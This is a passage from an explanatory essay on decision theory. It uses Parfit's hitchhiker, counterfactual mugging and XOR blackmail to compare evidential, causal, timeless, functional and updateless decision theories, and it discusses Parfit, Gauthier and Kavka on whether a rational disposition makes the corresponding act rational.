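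Ainslie combines this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and then more slowly. For example, suppose a reward of size A that arrives in D days is worth A / (1 + D) now. A person who can have 55 today or 100 tomorrow values these at 55 and 50, so she takes the 55. Now suppose she will face the same choice again in 10 days and in 20 days, and expects to choose each time as she chooses today. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth about 62.6 to her, and waiting every time is worth about 62.9, so she waits. The only change to today's choice is that she now treats it as evidence of how she will choose later.

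Ahmed, who defends EDT, has also worked on self-control and on present choices as evidence about later ones. Cases like the diet appeal to evidentialists because the reasoning looks like ordinary good sense, whereas taking one box in Newcomb's problem strikes many people as superstition. But these cases don't support paying after a single rescue. The dieter refuses cake now because doing so is evidence that she will refuse it later, while the traveller in town has already had the ride she would be paying for.

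### Do the selves want different things?

The blog post *You're Not One "You"*, which favours EDT, takes the idea of short-lived agents further by denying that a single traveller makes both choices. It starts with a coin toss involving three people. On heads, Bob wins $2 if and only if a predictor forecasts that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, so she likes the arrangement, which is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars on average. But Clare cares only about herself, so she has no reason to pay once the coin has landed tails, and few people would call her irrational for refusing.

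According to the post, one person who plays all three parts is in much the same position. Before the toss she is like Alice, and after tails she is like Clare. Each self tries to maximise expected value across her own possible futures. The desert self's futures include dying of thirst, but the town self's all begin in town. If the town self refuses to pay, two agents with different aims have failed to cooperate, and neither has made a mistake. The desert self would pay for a binding contract, but this doesn't count against EDT, since people often make contracts with others whose aims differ from their own.

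The comparison with Alice and Clare exaggerates the disagreement between the traveller's two selves. Clare doesn't care what happens to Bob, while the two selves agree on the value of every outcome in the story. If someone blindfolded the town self and made her forget the journey, she would again want the payment to go through. The selves rank the options differently only because one of them knows more. The post is right that they average over different sets of futures, but describing this as caring about different things is misleading.

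Pettigrew's examples in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), which asks whose values should count when a person's values change during her life, are closer to a real conflict of aims. In one, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity after he retires. He would like to sign, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The older Fernando would object even if he had learned nothing new about the world. The hitchhiker's values, by contrast, are the same before and after the ride.

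The hitchhiker could also care less about her later self than the case assumes. Ahmed (2018) examines the idea that it is rational to care less about one's distant future because less of oneself will be there to enjoy it. He argues that the usual version of this idea supports only a kind of discounting that would let others exploit anyone who practises it. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. The hitchhiker's problem is the same whoever is right. If her desert self valued everything that happened in town at half its normal rate, paying would be worth 494,505 to her and refusing 5,000, so she would still want her later self to pay.

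Making the town self fonder of the desert self wouldn't help either, because the desert self has already had her ride. The town self would have a reason to pay only if she cared about how good the desert self's prospects were before the driver decided. This is an unusual concern, although it may be what loyalty to one's past self consists of.

The post also objects to the argument that FDT must be better because its followers end up richer. They do better on average if we count everyone who starts in the desert, but among those who reach town, a refuser has 1,000 more than a payer. The post argues that we can't justify favouring the desert self's point of view by showing that this serves the desert self. It admits that an evidentialist's matching argument for the town self is equally circular, and finds no neutral way to decide which self should have priority. This is a fair criticism of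 anyone who treats the number of survivors as proof. It is weaker if the traveller sees the whole journey as part of one life, because she then has a reason to judge from the start of the journey that doesn't depend on first accepting FDT.

### How much alike two reasoners must be

Those who accept the logical link often have a different idea of what an agent is. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI contrasts two starting points, "I am a physical object" and "I am an algorithm". He thinks that most decision theorists have not really considered the second, and that the paper on FDT was mainly an attempt to argue for it. On the first view, the traveller controls only her own body at the cash machine, while on the second she acts wherever her algorithm runs. Garrabrant treats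 this as separate from whether she should use causal or evidential conditionals and whether she should update.

Demski adds that an agent can't change her whole algorithm, so she shouldn't evaluate different algorithms as though she could pick one. As he sees it, the central idea is that she should think as if she controlled every place where she is running, not just one.

This idea fits Andy and his copy better than it fits the hitchhiker. The driver is looking at the traveller's face, not running her algorithm, and he may think about money and promises differently from her. Her earlier self in the desert does run the same algorithm as her later self, but with a different input. So even if the traveller thinks of herself as an algorithm, she still needs a reason to believe that the driver's forecast depends on its output.

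Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, asked the MIRI researchers what it means for other agents to "sufficiently resemble" oneself. For example, how could a voter in a presidential election estimate how many votes her decision is worth beyond her own? Demski's own answer was evidential. She should ask how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, and then how much that correlation would change if she forgot some of what she knows. He said that forgetting usually strengthens the correlation a great deal, but he doubted that this would matter much in an election, because few voters decide by such unusual reasoning. Each of those few should therefore act more or less as if she had only one vote.

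A reader proposed a smaller election to test the idea but left the calculation for later. Ten people choose between two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing the first candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and the two possibilities are equally likely. If one voter finds herself choosing the first candidate, she should become 60% confident that the electorate leans that way. The chance that any other voter supports the first candidate is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If she chooses the second candidate, that chance falls to 48%. The difference adds up to 0.36 votes over the nine other voters, so her decision is worth 1.36 votes to the first candidate under EDT and 1 under CDT.

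How many votes her decision is worth under TDT depends on why the voters lean the same way, which the example leaves out. If they all work through the same argument, her output may also be theirs. But if they lean the same way because they all watched the same advertisement, their votes correlate just as strongly, yet her output has no influence on theirs and her decision is worth 1 vote.

One could reasonably ask why TDT lets the traveller choose as though she were setting the output of her reasoning, but not as though she were setting her genes. Her choice is evidence about both, and genes also carry instructions, which cells follow much as a computer follows a program. A defender of TDT can answer that nobody had to work out what she would decide to give her those genes. If her reasoning had produced a different output, her genes would have been the same, but the driver's forecast would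 probably have been different.

This answer relies on changing the output while keeping the reasoning fixed, an impossible supposition that is central to TDT. If we instead supposed that she reasoned differently, we might also have to suppose that she had different genes to explain why. So the boundary comes from where TDT intervenes, not from any general difference between minds and bodies.

Nor does TDT set a minimum degree of likeness. With the payoffs used here, an evenly accurate driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, provided that his accuracy comes from tracking her output. It is harder to tell whether it does. Imagine three drivers who are each right 70% of the time:

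- One pictures the traveller at the cash machine and follows her reasoning to its conclusion. His forecast depends on her output, so she should pay.
- One has noticed that people in expensive shoes rarely pay. Her shoes, like the freckles in the earlier example, don't depend on her output, so she should refuse.
- One has met many followers of CDT, none of whom paid, and recognises her as another. He doesn't reason about her choice at all.

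The third driver is difficult to classify. His rule doesn't involve working out her decision, but he learned it from people whose decisions came from nearly the same calculation as hers. If that calculation had given the opposite result, they would have paid and he would have learned the opposite rule. His forecast therefore depends on her output if and only if their calculation and hers count as one computation. They count as different computations if the description includes each person's name, debts and memories, but as the same one if it includes only the payoffs and the theory. TDT has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, and the traveller's decision can depend on which one she uses.

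### Whether the link needs metaphysics

In July 2026, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argued that debates about FDT tend to avoid the real point of disagreement. Its example is a nearly perfect predictor who demands 100 dollars to keep an embarrassing secret, and who would not have made the threat without predicting payment. Almost everyone agrees that becoming a person who refuses such demands is beneficial. But this doesn't give someone a reason to refuse if she is already facing the threat and has never thought about the problem before. The post argues that making sense of her refusal requires a claim about reality, and it describes three candidates.

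Three views can apply to the traveller in town. On the first, there are other branches of reality in which the driver has yet to decide, and by paying she ensures that he rescues her there. On the second, there is only one reality, but refusing to pay would make it true that he never took her. On the third, she may be the abstract computation whose result determines what happens in the physical world, rather than the woman at the cash machine.

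Each of the three metaphysical claims has its own difficulty in the hitchhiker case. If there are other branches, a selfish traveller needs a reason to care about the people in them. If refusing would change what happened, she has to explain how a refuser whom the driver took by mistake can be standing in town with all her money. And if she may be only an abstract computation, she must doubt whether she is having any experience at all, which is a much stranger doubt than whether the town is a hallucination. The post rejects that kind of scepticism, although it is sympathetic to all three claims.

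Defenders of FDT often reply that every decision theory requires agents to imagine things that won't happen. According to the post, however, the traveller under CDT imagines an act she could make real by choosing it, while under FDT she imagines an act that would probably mean she was never in town to perform it.

The post is right that the traveller needs some further reason, but it has not shown that the reason must be metaphysical. "If my computation had returned 'refuse', I would probably have died in the desert" can be true in a single, ordinary reality, like the earlier claim about the bridge and its bolts. It is still unclear why this truth should guide someone who is safely in town. The answer could be a claim about other branches, but it could also be a claim about what rational choice consists in, which would not require her to believe anything unusual about the world.

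Wei Dai replied that he had been open about the metaphysics of his 2009 proposal. It describes the decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and suggests taking seriously the idea that all such structures exist. One objection in the discussion was that branches are a natural way to think about a coin that could have landed either way, but are less help with logic. The driver may have judged the hitchhiker correctly in one branch and wrongly in another, but her computation returns the same output for the same input in every branch. The existence of many worlds therefore doesn't explain what she is imagining when she considers the other output.

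A companion piece from the same month, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, tries to avoid most of the metaphysics. It proposes, for the hitchhiker as for other cases, committing now, once and for all, to whatever it would later turn out to have been good to commit to. The link between the selves is then causal again, since a commitment made before the journey must still be effective at the cash machine. This could save a traveller whose commitments bind her. If they don't, her later self in town remembers making the commitment but can still ask, under CDT or EDT, what she would gain by keeping it.

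## Choosing acts and choosing policies

A commitment made in the desert saves the traveller only if it still binds her at the cash machine. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she doesn't need a commitment. She works out which policy was best given the beliefs she held before the driver decided, and follows it, even if she first thinks about the problem in town.

### How UDT reaches its answer

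Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the decision-maker as a program, S, that takes an input X and returns an output Y. S contains a weighted list of other programs, each representing a way the world might be. For each output it could return, S finds where those programs run S on input X, or run something logically equivalent, and estimates how each program would turn out if S returned that output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

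The input never changes the weights. A traveller who updates on seeing the town discards every possibility in which the driver left her behind and scales up the rest. S discards nothing. It can ignore a program in which nothing depends on what it would return for X, since such a program adds the same amount to every option. But the possibility that the driver leaves her behind depends on what S would return in town, because that is what he forecasts. So it stays in the sum:

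- S returns "pay" in town: 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010
- S returns "refuse" in town: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

She pays. For a traveller who follows UDT, seeing the town only settles which entry of her policy to act on.

Dai's own example was counterfactual mugging, with smaller sums than those used earlier. The agent starts with 100 dollars. If a fair coin lands heads, Omega asks for all of it. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives her another 10,000 dollars, provided it predicts that she would have paid after heads. If Omega never errs, returning "pay" for the input "heads" has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 dollars, and returning "refuse" has an expected value of 100 dollars, so she pays even after seeing heads. Dai required only that paying make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these sums, an Omega that is equally accurate about agents who pay and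 agents who refuse has to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

Dai's second example was meant to show that an agent can learn without updating. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours drawn so far and must state a probability of red. It scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. Its best output is 1/2 for an empty list and 4/9 after one red ball, the same as for someone who updates. S can learn because it can return different outputs for different inputs. Updating and not updating give different results only when what S would do on one input affects how well it does in situations where it receives another input, or none.

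In the 2009 post, S chooses only an output for the input it has received, not a whole policy. In a comment on *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory, Dai explained that the original version never explicitly optimised S as a whole, on the assumption that good individual outputs would add up to a good policy, but they may not. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry, describes a case in which an agent sees how a coin landed and then asks for either 10 or 20 dollars. She gets nothing if a simulation of her, shown the other side of the coin, asks for a different sum. Suppose she treats the simulation's answer as independent of her own and assigns probability *r* to its being 10. Asking for 10 is then worth 10 × *r* and asking for 20 is worth 20 × (1 − *r*), so she asks for 10 whenever *r* exceeds two-thirds. If she reasons the same way on both sides of the coin, she gets 10 dollars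 when she could have had 20.

The revised theory, UDT 1.1, avoids this by comparing complete policies. McAllister (2011) set out the procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one, *f*\*. When the input X arrives, she returns *f*\*(X). If she remembers *f*\*, she never has to calculate an expected utility again. In the coin case, asking for 20 on both sides is worth 20, asking for 10 on both sides is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The hitchhiker has a choice on only one input, the sight of the town, so both versions of UDT give her the same answer.

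### Four versions of EDT

UDT differs from ordinary EDT in two ways. The agent evaluates policies instead of acts, and she uses her prior beliefs instead of her updated ones. We can ask whether one change alone would make a follower of EDT pay the driver. Since each can be made without the other, there are four versions of EDT to check.

The earlier example of 200 travellers, 100 payers and 100 refusers, shows the difference. Under each version of EDT, the traveller compares two groups among the 200 and values each option at the average result in its group.

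| What she evaluates | Beliefs | Group for "pay" | Group for "refuse" | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Updated | The 99 in town who pay | The 1 in town who refuses | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Act | Prior | The 99 who hand over the money | The 1 who is asked for it and keeps it | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Policy | Updated | The 99 in town who would pay | The 1 in town who would refuse | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
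| Policy | Prior | All 100 who would pay | All 100 who would refuse | 989,010 | 10,000 |

She pays only if she makes both changes.

In the second row, surprisingly, the traveller refuses to pay even though she has set aside everything she learned from arriving. She can pay or refuse at the cash machine only if she is in town, so either act implies that she was rescued. P(rescued | she pays in town) and P(rescued | she refuses in town) are both 1, whether or not she has already taken account of being in town. Setting aside the observation makes no difference, because conditioning on either act restores the same information. A policy does not imply that she was rescued, since a traveller can be disposed to pay in town and still die in the desert.

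"Not paying" shouldn't include people who were never rescued, because dying in the desert is no longer an option for anyone at a cash machine. Including them would make paying look far better. Of the 200 people, 101 don't pay, namely the 100 refusers and the one payer whom the driver misread, and only one of the 101 is rescued, so their average is about 9,900. The broader definition also doesn't favor paying in counterfactual mugging. An agent there pays only after heads and loses 1,000 by it, while the people who don't pay include everyone for whom the coin landed tails, some of whom are a million richer. Paying Omega therefore looks even worse than before.

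This affects how to read the formula in *Updateless Decision Theory*, which presents the first version of UDT as EDT's formula with the observation left out. If "pay" means the physical act, the formula is the second row of the table, and the hitchhiker refuses. To get the result Dai wanted, "pay" has to mean that S returns "pay" when its input is the town. That is a fact about S even if S never receives that input, and it is in effect one entry of a policy.

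In the third row, the traveller considers what sort of person she is, but only among people who have reached town. Everyone there has been rescued, including anyone who would refuse to pay, so learning that she has the policy of paying is no better news than learning that she pays. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked for a case that separates evaluating policies with updated beliefs from being fully updateless, and Abram Demski offered counterfactual mugging. Parfit's hitchhiker also separates the two for an evidentialist.

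### Where EDT and TDT part

Under TDT the traveller also updates, yet TDT is supposed to have her pay. The next table compares it with the versions of EDT and UDT. The row for TDT assumes that she began with a 50% credence that she would pay, and that she updates before performing surgery on the graph. She pays the driver and refuses Omega only if she does the two steps in that order.

| | Does she update? | Can the rescue differ between her options? | Value of paying the driver | Value of refusing | Driver | Omega, after heads |
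|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | No | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| TDT | Yes | Yes | 989,010 | 10,000 | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT with policies and prior beliefs | No | Yes | 989,010 | 10,000 | Pays | Pays |
| UDT | No | Yes | 989,010 | 10,000 | Pays | Pays |

EDT and TDT agree that, once in town, she should be certain of her rescue and nearly certain that the driver predicted she would pay. They disagree about whether, when she considers a choice, she may suppose that something she has observed is false. EDT uses conditional probabilities, which don't allow this, because P(rescued | refuse, in town) is conditional on her being in town and must equal 1. The TDT traveller chooses an act using a counterfactual, which can contradict what she has observed, as in the earlier judgment that a bridge would have collapsed without its bolts.

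So the usual contrast between a theory that refuses and a theory that pays combines two disagreements, one about whether to update and one about which kind of conditional to use. If both theories update, the kind of conditional decides whether the hitchhiker pays the driver. If neither updates and both evaluate policies, she pays under either, so the kind of conditional doesn't matter in this case. It still matters for the driver who likes freckles. An updateless evidentialist without the tickle defence would adopt the policy of paying him, but an agent who sets logical nodes would not.

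Dai's UDT is closer in spirit to EDT, but it is hard to place between these two. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Dai still wanted something like ordinary conditioning, applied to a probability distribution that includes uncertainty about logic. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar, evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on her decision function having a certain output. They didn't adopt it because nobody had defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement, and the statement that her function has a given output is false for every output except the actual one.

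### Sorting the theories

*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* discusses how many separate choices a decision theory involves. Carlsmith started with two, whether an agent uses conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether she judges acts by her current information or policies by a prior. On that scheme, FDT looked to him like CDT without updating. Scott Garrabrant added a third, whether the agent regards herself as a physical object or as an algorithm, which makes eight combinations. Demski then divided Garrabrant's question into three options, in which the agent thinks of herself as controlling the act of one body, the acts of all her instances, or her policy, and this raised the total to twelve.

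The extra division explains a confusion that Demski thought had once been common on LessWrong. Someone can understand that she controls every instance of her reasoning, and so take one box in Newcomb's problem, without understanding that she also controls what she would do in situations she may never meet. The version with transparent boxes baffles her because the predictor responds to what she would do if she saw a full box, just as the hitchhiker's driver responds to what she would do once she reached town.

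Demski and Rob Bensinger, who published the exchange, disagreed about whether FDT includes TDT. Demski said that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that "updateful FDT is basically TDT". Bensinger didn't think FDT was ever meant to include TDT. He said the 2017 paper was supposed to commit its readers to identifying with their algorithm and to not updating, while staying neutral between conditionals and counterfactuals, but had failed to make that neutrality clear.

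Garrabrant and Demski also disagreed about which answers are right. Garrabrant reported a general consensus at MIRI and on LessWrong in favour of not updating, and called the choice between CDT and EDT more controversial. Demski considered both debates live. He said it was reasonable to think, as he had at times, that updatelessness is "doomed" and that some other way of getting an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging is needed. Garrabrant was drawn to the view that an ideal reasoner would follow an updateless EDT and identify with her algorithm. But he warned that real agents aren't ideal reasoners, and that one who naively pretends to be could cause a catastrophe.

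The most important cell in Demski's scheme for the hitchhiker is the one he gives to TDT, where the agent controls a policy but is not updateless. If she uses conditionals, she refuses, as in the third row of the EDT table. If she uses counterfactuals, she may pay, but only if the counterfactual can include her not having arrived. Knowing that a theory "updates and evaluates policies" is therefore not enough to determine whether she pays.

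### Formal versions

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, defined two evidential theories for an agent who acts and observes many times in turn. At each step she has a history *h* of past acts and observations, and she needs the probability of the next observation *e* if she now does *a*. In the action-evidential theory, this is

P(*e* | *h*, *a*)

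and in the policy-evidential theory it is

P(*e* | *h*, *a*, the policy she will follow from then on).

The policy-evidential agent treats her plans for situations that may never arise as evidence about the world now. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten she meets, takes this plan as a sign that she is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets that reassurance only when she meets a kitten, so she pays for the test.

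Neither agent would pay the driver, because the history *h* appears in both formulas, and at the cash machine it includes her arrival in town. The policy-evidential agent can't save herself earlier, in the desert, by adopting the policy of paying, even though adopting it would be good news. The definition admits only policies that are still optimal at every later step, and paying is not optimal once she is in town. Everitt and colleagues give a parallel example of an agent who dislikes rain and wants to make it less likely by planning to do something wildly improbable if it rains. She can't adopt this plan, because she would have no reason to carry it out once it rained.

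In the paper's variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, both evidential agents avoid looking, for the same reason that the hitchhiker would buy the blindfold. According to the paper, the winning move is to be indifferent about looking and take one box regardless, but none of its theories produces this behavior. The paper also proves that there is only one causal version, because intervening to set future acts gives an agent no evidence about anything already in place.

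That last result seems to conflict with the 2023 claim by MacDermott and colleagues that a version of CDT that chooses policies would take one box when both are transparent, but "policy" has a different meaning in each paper. In the 2015 paper, intervening on a policy sets the agent's acts one after another without changing the predictor's information. In the 2023 paper, the decision rule has its own node, with an arrow to the prediction, so intervening on the rule also affects the prediction. Only the second kind of policy includes the disposition that the driver sees in the traveller's face.

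MacDermott and colleagues reduce Garrabrant's three questions to two. They argue that it makes no difference to an evidentialist whether she is a body or an algorithm, because her decision is evidence about what similar agents decide, and vice versa. They therefore treat the algorithm view as a rival account of causation, and classify theories as evidential, causal or functional, and as updating or updateless. When both boxes are transparent, agents who follow any of the three updating theories take both boxes, while those who follow any of the three updateless theories take one.

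One of their six theories is an updating FDT, which takes two boxes and so would refuse to pay the driver. Their formula puts the intervention before the update, and a TDT traveller who followed that order would refuse too. Demski identified TDT with a theory that is also called updating FDT, but Yudkowsky reported that TDT pays.

They see a practical advantage in updateless EDT. One can apply ordinary EDT just by watching similar agents and recording what they saw, what they did and how they fared. CDT needs something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns acts that no predictor could have foreseen. For FDT, nobody knows even in principle what observations would show how the world depends on a logical variable. Updateless EDT needs only correlations, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that philosophers regard as doubtful, such as the one where a gene causes both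 smoking and cancer, so they conclude that it is probably an adequate substitute. In Parfit's hitchhiker, however, the correlations would be hard to measure, because one would need to know which of the travellers left behind would have refused to pay, and none of them got the chance to choose.

### Blackmail by letter

Dropping the update makes a follower of EDT pay the driver, but it makes the same agent refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the original version, called "evidential blackmail", which has an artificial agent that trades shares instead of a householder, and a rumoured scandal instead of termites. The agent gives the scandal a 0.4% chance and would lose $150 million if it were real. An honest researcher who predicts the agent perfectly sends a message demanding $100 million if and only if either there is a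 scandal or the agent will pay, but not both.

Once the message has arrived, the agent pays under ordinary EDT, because paying goes with a loss of 100 million and refusing with a loss of 150 million. Now compare the two policies by the beliefs held before the message:

- Pay if asked: 0.996 × (−100 million) + 0.004 × (−150 million) = −100.2 million
- Refuse if asked: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × (−150 million) = −0.6 million

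An agent that uses EDT to choose a policy from its prior beliefs refuses to pay. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, because the policy doesn't affect whether a scandal has occurred. The policy affects only the cases in which the researcher sends the message. Out of 1,000 agents that would pay, 996 receive it, and out of 1,000 that would refuse, only 4 do.

The two half-measures fail here as they did in the hitchhiker case. An agent that evaluates acts still compares 100 million with 150 million even if it ignores what it has seen, because "pay on receiving the message" implies that the message arrived. An agent that evaluates policies after updating on the message makes the same comparison. Among agents who face the choice, payers do better in this case and refusers do better in Parfit's, but both results reverse when the comparison includes everyone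 who might have faced it.

The tickle defence, which is available in the smoking gene case, doesn't apply here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly. Once the message has arrived, it links the act directly to the scandal, and no fact about the agent's motives can weaken that link. An EDT agent can avoid paying only if it is so certain of refusing that it gives payment a probability of zero, in which case the formula can't evaluate payment.

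Followers of CDT also refuse, so the case also separates CDT from EDT among theories that update. MacDermott and colleagues add that their updating FDT intuitively disagrees with EDT about the case. As with the termite letter, the two disagree only if the agent updates before it supposes an output, which is not the order in their formula.

### Which prior?

Each updateless calculation so far has used the agent's beliefs from a conveniently chosen moment. The hitchhiker's beliefs date from after the driver stopped but before he made up his mind, and the trading agent's from after the rumour but before the message. If we use the hitchhiker's beliefs from a few minutes later, when she is already in the car, the policy of paying is worth 999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000,000. She then refuses, even if she always keeps to the policy she chose. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision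 theory*, Demski described the choice of which prior the agent should use, and how much of her knowledge she should set aside, as "a basic problem with UDT".

The date at which the agent chooses its policy matters even more in a causal version of the theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. At any time *t*, it would choose to become an agent that always follows the policy that looked best at *t*. This protects it against predictors who study it later, but not against one who copied its original code earlier, because nothing it does now can cause a change in that copy. A hitchhiker would have the same problem if her driver relied on a brain scan from her infancy. If she chose her policy causally at the age of twenty, her chance of rescue *p* would be the same whether she chose to pay or refuse, and refusing would be worth 1,000 × *p* more. UDT doesn't have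 this weakness, since the old scan and the adult both depend on what S returns.

An obvious proposal is to go back as far as possible, to the beliefs the agent had before she observed anything. She would then pay Omega even if the coin had landed a century before her birth and she had read the result at school. But very early beliefs may be foolish, and an updateless agent can't always escape them by learning better. Suppose that the hitchhiker was born 60% confident that the desert belongs to a contrary driver, who is right 99% of the time and rescues, free of charge, only people who would refuse to pay an ordinary driver even after seeing proof that he himself didn't exist. She has since seen the proof. An ordinary driver has brought her to town and is waiting at the cash machine. By her first beliefs, the two policies are worth

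- Pay: 0.4 × 989,010 + 0.6 × 10,000 = 401,604
- Refuse: 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 990,000 = 598,000

So she refuses because of a driver she knows to be imaginary. In the urn case, she could adapt to what she saw because no one rewarded her for what she would have done after a different draw. The contrary driver does reward her for what she would do in other circumstances, and one of those he asks about is her having evidence that he does not exist. If we judge her choice by what she believed on the morning of her journey, when she already had the proof, paying is best.

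Dai's original scheme obscures the difficulty without removing it. The weights on the programs belong to S from the start, and Dai treated them as part of what the agent cares about. On that view, a hitchhiker who refuses because of the contrary driver cares about a world that doesn't exist, but she isn't mistaken about anything. In the discussion below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a participant suggested that an artificial agent should return whatever its creator would have entered for input X in a giant table of optimal outputs, compiled when the program was written. That would settle when the prior was fixed and whose it was, but a human traveller has no such creator. Demski doubted that realistic agents have a prior at all, and suggested that they might have only a succession of half-coherent states of belief.

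It is harder for an agent to set aside a mathematical fact than to set aside her knowledge that she has reached town. Suppose that Omega uses the parity of 123 × 456 instead of a coin toss. It asks for 1,000 if the product is even, and if the product were odd, it would pay 1,000,000 to anyone it predicted would have paid in the even case. An agent who treats even and odd as equally likely values paying at 499,500. One who remembers that the product is 56,088 values it at −1,000. To be updateless about the product, she would have to set aside the result of the multiplication while keeping enough arithmetic to calculate the 499,500. *Updateless Decision Theory* says that the theory of such logical uncertainty is not yet properly formalised and that much of the research on UDT is about it.

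## Whether it is rational to pay once you are safe

Paying is the better policy before the driver makes his forecast, but once the traveller reaches the cash machine, refusing is the better act. Further calculation can't settle which comparison a rational traveller should act on. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone proposed TDT. Parfit discussed it in the book that introduced the hitchhiker, and David Gauthier took the opposite side in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

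### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit thought that it could be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family either way, so he swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats no longer influence what he does, so the robber has nothing to gain by making them. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. The self-interest theory that Parfit was examining leads to a similar verdict on the hitchhiker. It is rational for her to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for her, but if she succeeds, she will act irrationally when she pays.

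MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, defends much the same division but dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. He holds that the right disposition to have leads to the wrong act. He compares this with utilitarianism, where someone who keeps promises and stands by friends without calculating may do more good than someone who tries to work out the best consequences every time, even though keeping some of those promises will do less good than breaking them would have.

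Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) discusses Gauthier's example of two farmers, which comes from David Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and you will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. Once my harvest is in, I gain nothing by helping you. Gauthier thought that a rational farmer would still help, because he got his own harvest in by being the sort of person who returns help. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay.

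Parfit answered with a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by threatening to blow them both up. The slave could escape by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, since his master would then gain nothing by making them. This is a good gamble. But suppose he makes the change and the master, in a lapse, threatens him anyway. The slave ignores the threat and they both die. If Gauthier's principle is correct, the slave acted rationally in ignoring the threat, even though he knew that doing so would kill him. Parfit thought this was plainly false.

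Gauthier later weakened his position. Greene (2018) reports in *Success-First Decision Theories* that by 1993 Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test because she ends up with 999,000, whereas without the plan she would almost certainly have died. The slave's plan fails because he would still be alive without it. The revised rule therefore supports keeping a promise that has brought a benefit, but not standing firm against a threat that the plan has failed to prevent. Greene points out the drawback that an agent who follows this rule can't deter anyone who knows she follows it.

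### Intending to pay and paying

In the desert, the traveller needs the driver to expect payment. A sincere intention to pay is not enough, and the dispute is not about whether she can form one. Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle helps distinguish the intention from the expectation. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and the money will be in your account hours before the time comes.

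Kavka thought that a rational person couldn't win the money. She knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she knows she won't, and she can't intend to do what she knows she won't do. Gauthier disagreed. He thought that a person who sincerely forms the intention has committed herself, and that the rational act in the afternoon is then the best one compatible with that commitment, which is to drink.

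However, the billionaire rewards a state of mind, while the driver responds to a forecast of an act. Greene argues that this makes the toxin puzzle a poor test of how an agent should act. If she can form the intention before midnight and drop it a minute later, she gets the million and stays well. An agent who always does whatever is best at the time would do both, so she loses nothing by choosing that way. The hitchhiker can't do the same, because if she intends to pay but would drop the intention on arrival, she is a refuser, and the driver leaves her behind 99 times in 100.

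Being bound to act also has different effects in the two cases. Suppose that a machine will force the toxin down your throat tomorrow, whether or not you want it then. You will certainly drink it, but you may not intend to, so the billionaire may still owe you nothing. If he instead paid everyone he predicted would drink, you would get the money, and the puzzle would have the same structure as the hitchhiker's. So even a proof that the hitchhiker can rationally intend to pay would not get her a ride or show that she should pay once she has had one.

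### The argument from success

The best-known argument for paying is that payers live and refusers die. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Travellers who would pay do much better on average than travellers who would refuse.
2. This is because of how they would choose, and not because of luck, false beliefs or lesser abilities.
3. If one way of choosing does better than another when everything else is equal, it is the more rational of the two.
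4. An act is rational if the most rational way of choosing leads to it.

It follows that the traveller acts rationally when she pays.

The first premise restates the comparison of policies, 989,010 against 10,000. Defenders of CDT have traditionally attacked the second premise. David Lewis, discussing Newcomb's problem, said that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", and two-boxers often add that nobody should expect rational people to do well when someone rewards irrationality. Greene replies that the predictor doesn't care how anyone reaches a decision. A traveller who follows CDT but would feel terrible guilt if she broke her word would pay, which is rational by her own theory, and the driver would take her because he considers only whether she will pay, not why.

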